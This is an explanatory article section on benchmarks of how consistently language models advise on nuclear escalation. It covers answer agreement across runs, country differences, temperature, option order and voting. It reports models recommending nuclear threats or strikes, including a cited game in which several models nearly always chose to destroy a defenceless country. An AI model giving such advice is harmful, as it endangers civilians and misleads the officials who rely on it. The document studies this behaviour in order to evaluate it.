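In Payne's crisis games, the same model could be cautious or reckless depending on the deadline. A simpler test is to ask a model the same question twice and compare the answers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which they published in August and revised in November. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which tests AI models and sells training data. On questions about nuclear escalation, two answers from the same model matched only about two-thirds of the time.

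### From a scenario to a recorded answer

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed country has to decide how far to escalate a crisis. The other 75 are split evenly between arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The specialists drew on academic research and reviewed each other's work, and military officers judged a sample valid.

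The researchers then put different countries in the leading role and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts, 5,916 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

An invented escalation question shows the steps. Suppose the scenario describes a country that is losing a border war and asks how it should respond. The program inserts a real country, such as Pakistan. It uses three versions of the prompt:

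- one with nothing added
- one with a warning that the country's survival is at stake and a mention of a strategic nuclear strike
- one with the same warning and a mention of a tactical strike, which uses a nuclear weapon on the battlefield

The model must choose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The program shuffles these options before every run, so the nuclear threat might be option B the first time and option E the second. The model gives a short reason and a letter, and the program converts the letter back into the option. If the model answers B and then E, the program records a nuclear threat both times, so the answers agree.

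In a real example from Jensen and colleagues, Meta's Llama chose to threaten conventional force in four runs and to use it in the fifth.

### What the models chose

All five answers were the same on 43% of escalation prompts, and at least four were the same on 67%. Some disagreements were mild, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24% of prompts a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, and on 11% it recommended no escalation in at least one answer and a nuclear threat or strike in another.

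| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Both "no escalation" and nuclear answers | Share of answers choosing nuclear threat or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 23% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 8% | 15% |
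| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | 11% | 14% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Claude never chose to use a nuclear weapon, and GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9% of answers, although it was also the most consistent model.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The exception, Claude, chose them most often when advising Pakistan. Across all models, the rate was 31% for North Korea and just under 10% for the United States. GLM's rates were 55% and 13%. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference between countries a bias, because the best strategy may differ too. A planner forecasting North Korea's behaviour might even want a model to make the distinction, but the benchmark cannot show whether the models understand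 North Korean strategy or are repeating the country's reputation.

Adding the warning about survival and the mention of a strategic strike made three models more likely to choose a nuclear option. The rate rose from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 21% to 25% for GLM and from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2. A briefing in a real crisis would probably include sentences like these.

Only six of the 380,560 answers were refusals, fewer than the Pentagon's worries about uncooperative models might suggest, but the questions were multiple-choice and politely worded. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites research in which models often switched between refusing and obeying the same harmful request.

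### "None of the above"

A model's answers may vary because none of the options matches the advice it would otherwise give. In one question, about how Australia should deal with nuclear facilities in a country that might collapse, the options were a military operation, covert sabotage or no action. DeepSeek's response was that diplomacy and economic measures would be best, and it answered "D", which was not on the list, so the program recorded a failure.

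Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to one prompt from each of 17 scenarios and asked the models what they would do instead. The models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, including 14 of the 24 about arms control, where each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. On escalation they chose it in 12 of 64 answers, usually to propose a combination of measures.

The list of options may therefore explain some of the disagreement. A model that recommends negotiating while moving ships into position might pick "no escalation" in one run and a conventional threat in the next without changing its plan. This explanation is much less convincing when a model alternates between no escalation and a nuclear threat.

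### What disagreement means without a right answer

Jensen and colleagues did not mark any answer as correct, because experts can disagree sharply about such questions. But inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. If a question has one best answer, two different answers can't both be right. Even if each model's most common answer to every escalation prompt were the best one, an officer who asked only once would get a worse answer about one time in five.

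If two options are about equally good, it may not matter which the model picks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a program that graded answers and gave a probability for each verdict. In one repeated test, it changed its verdict only on cases it had rated close to 50–50. If nuclear advice worked the same way, disagreement between runs would be a useful sign of a close decision. But a model can rate two options as nearly equal even though one would be far more dangerous if it were the wrong choice.

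The models answer some questions quite consistently and others very inconsistently. If a model instead had the same 85% chance of giving its usual answer to every prompt, all five answers would match about 44% of the time, which is close to the real figure. But at least four would match 84% of the time, and the real figure is only 67%.

Models are also more consistent at some other tasks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave its usual judgement about 95% of the time when researchers repeated 19 test items five times each. At that rate, all five answers would match on roughly three-quarters of the items, compared with 47% of the escalation prompts. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most models made similar decisions about risk over 30 trials, although Grok 4 varied more. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that is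 consistent at one task will be consistent at another.

Consistency also doesn't show that the advice is good. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models that picked out important genes from a table often gave nearly the same list every time, but the list agreed poorly with a standard statistical analysis. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that it is unreliable on that question, but a model that answers consistently still has to pass other tests.

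Five runs are also too few to find rare mistakes. If a model recommends a nuclear strike 2% of the time in a given situation, there is a 90% chance that it won't do so in any of five runs. Testers would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

### Advice in the model's own words

An officer would normally ask for advice in words, without giving a list of options. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested how consistent such advice is, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Each model advised the American president in a slightly modified version of the Taiwan Strait crisis that Lamparth and colleagues had used to compare models with experts. The researchers collected 20 replies to the same prompt, compared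 all 190 pairs, and repeated this 20 times for each model.

The researchers used software that scores how much two texts differ in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered answers to ordinary factual questions. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning. The advice from all five models scored above that threshold, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

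One pair of GPT-4 replies scored 0.73. The first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated ship defences, and permission for crews to use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. The plans differ, but both are cautious and a president could follow most of both. The score measures how much the content differs, not how much more dangerous one plan is, so the study is stronger evidence that the advice varies than that the variation is dangerous.

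The replies became more alike after the scenario moved on to a specific incident, the misfire that caused Chinese casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the incident left fewer reasonable responses.

### Whether fixed settings or votes would help

Jensen and colleagues ran every model at temperature 1. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and at temperature *T* the chance of choosing a word with probability *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make it choose the most likely words more often.

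Suppose a model answers in a single word, and it gives a conventional threat a probability of 55% and a nuclear threat 45%. At temperature 1, 45 out of 100 officers who asked would get advice to make a nuclear threat. The number falls to 27 at a temperature of 0.2 and to none near 0. The advice is now repeatable, but the model's underlying probabilities are still almost equal, so a small change in the question could reverse their order and lead to every officer getting advice to make a nuclear threat.

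The results of Shrivastava and colleagues are consistent with this. They set the temperature of the OpenAI models to 0 and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The advice varied less than at temperature 1, but for most of the models it varied about as much as when the researchers repeated one prompt at temperature 0.2. This matters because officers in a real headquarters would word the same question differently.

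A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 models judge the same material five times at that setting. Agreement was at least 95.5%, but not perfect. Differences in computing hardware are one cause of such variation, according to research summarised in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026).

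The order of the options also affects the answers. In the arms-control questions, GPT-5.2 chose the second option 62% of the time, although shuffling should have made this about 50%. The effect was smaller in the escalation questions. Some of the measured inconsistency therefore comes from shuffling rather than from randomness in the model's choice of words. Fixing the order would make the answers match more often by giving the same option the advantage every time.

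In an earlier version of the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues kept the options in one order and allowed the models to reply only with a letter. Llama was the most consistent of the seven models on escalation, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Gemini was second to last. In the revised version, Gemini came first and Llama sixth of eight. Adding the sentences that warned about survival and mentioned a strategic strike raised Gemini's rate of nuclear answers from 4% to 21% in the earlier version, but in the revised version the rate was 13% with or without them. The researchers changed several things at once, so shuffling the options may not be the only reason the results differed. Still, a military that tested models in only one format could have chosen the wrong model.

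Another remedy is to ask the model five times and take the majority answer. This works well against rare errors. If a model has a 10% chance of recommending a nuclear threat and gives the same other answer the rest of the time, the majority answer will be the threat less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 45%, voting reduces it only to 41%. On up to 15% of the escalation prompts, no answer had a majority.

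Voting also doesn't correct a tendency that every run shares. If a deadline makes a model favour a nuclear strike, as it seemed to do with GPT-5.2 in Payne's games, five runs with the same deadline will probably favour it too. An officer might mistake a unanimous vote for agreement among five independent sources, even though all five answers came from the same model.

Computers can run the five copies at the same time, so a vote need not take much longer than a single answer. Showing the officer how the votes split would be more useful than reporting only the winner. From a split of three to two, he would learn that the model does not answer consistently and that he should rely on other evidence. He would learn less from a unanimous answer, because the model could be consistently wrong.

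### Reasoning in Japanese

Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, and they cite an experiment in which some models' advice changed dramatically with the language they reasoned in. In that experiment, nine models from six companies advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed country competing with unarmed Beta for a resource. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds, and the model chose Alpha's last move. Alpha had already prepared its weapons, so a launch would destroy Beta and win at once, and Beta could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention moral costs.

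When Alpha was already far ahead and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. In a contested game, its rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 53% to 13%. When the researchers kept the prompt in English but told Claude to reason in Japanese, its rate fell from 93% to 37%, so the language of the reasoning seems to matter as well as the language of the prompt.

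In Japanese, Claude wrote about moral costs and millions of civilian deaths, which the prompt had not mentioned. This may be because the Japanese writing about nuclear weapons that the models learned from focuses more on the victims. Claude also translated the prompts, so its wording might have contributed to its restraint, but that would not explain why Gemini changed too.

The result is awkward for an alliance because American and Japanese officers could give the same model the same facts and receive opposite advice, even if each found the model fairly consistent when repeating the question several times.

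Five of the other models recommended a launch in nearly every case, whatever the language. With Alpha far ahead, GPT-5.2 did so 100% of the time in English and 97% in Japanese. This advice was almost perfectly repeatable, but it was terrible, because it meant destroying a defenceless country in a contest that Alpha was already winning. Yet the same model almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. In the game, it was told to win and a launch carried no penalty, whereas in the benchmark it was asked how a real country should proceed. Its consistency in either test would have been a misleading guide to its behaviour in the other.

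### Newer models and human experts

The models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested are several generations old, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have all replaced theirs. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 might do better, but they need their own tests, because more capable models aren't always more consistent, according to research summarised in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*.

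It is also unclear how far the models fall short of human advisers, because Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions. Their closest human comparison uses the 40 "None of the above" answers. The two specialists who wrote the scenarios independently decided which listed option each proposal most resembled, and they agreed on 75% of them. They agreed on only 60% when judging whether a proposal was more or less restrained than the model's usual answer. But these figures measure agreement between two people classifying text, not how consistently one person would advise a president.

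Experts such as radiologists and fingerprint examiners sometimes reach different conclusions when researchers show them the same case twice, and generals probably do too. But a general remembers his earlier advice, and if he changes his mind, colleagues can ask him why. A model has no access to its earlier answers unless someone gives it a record of them, so two officers consulting it separately could receive conflicting advice without either of them knowing.

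Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the same scenarios. A fair comparison of consistency would require each expert to answer them twice, with enough time in between to forget the first answers.
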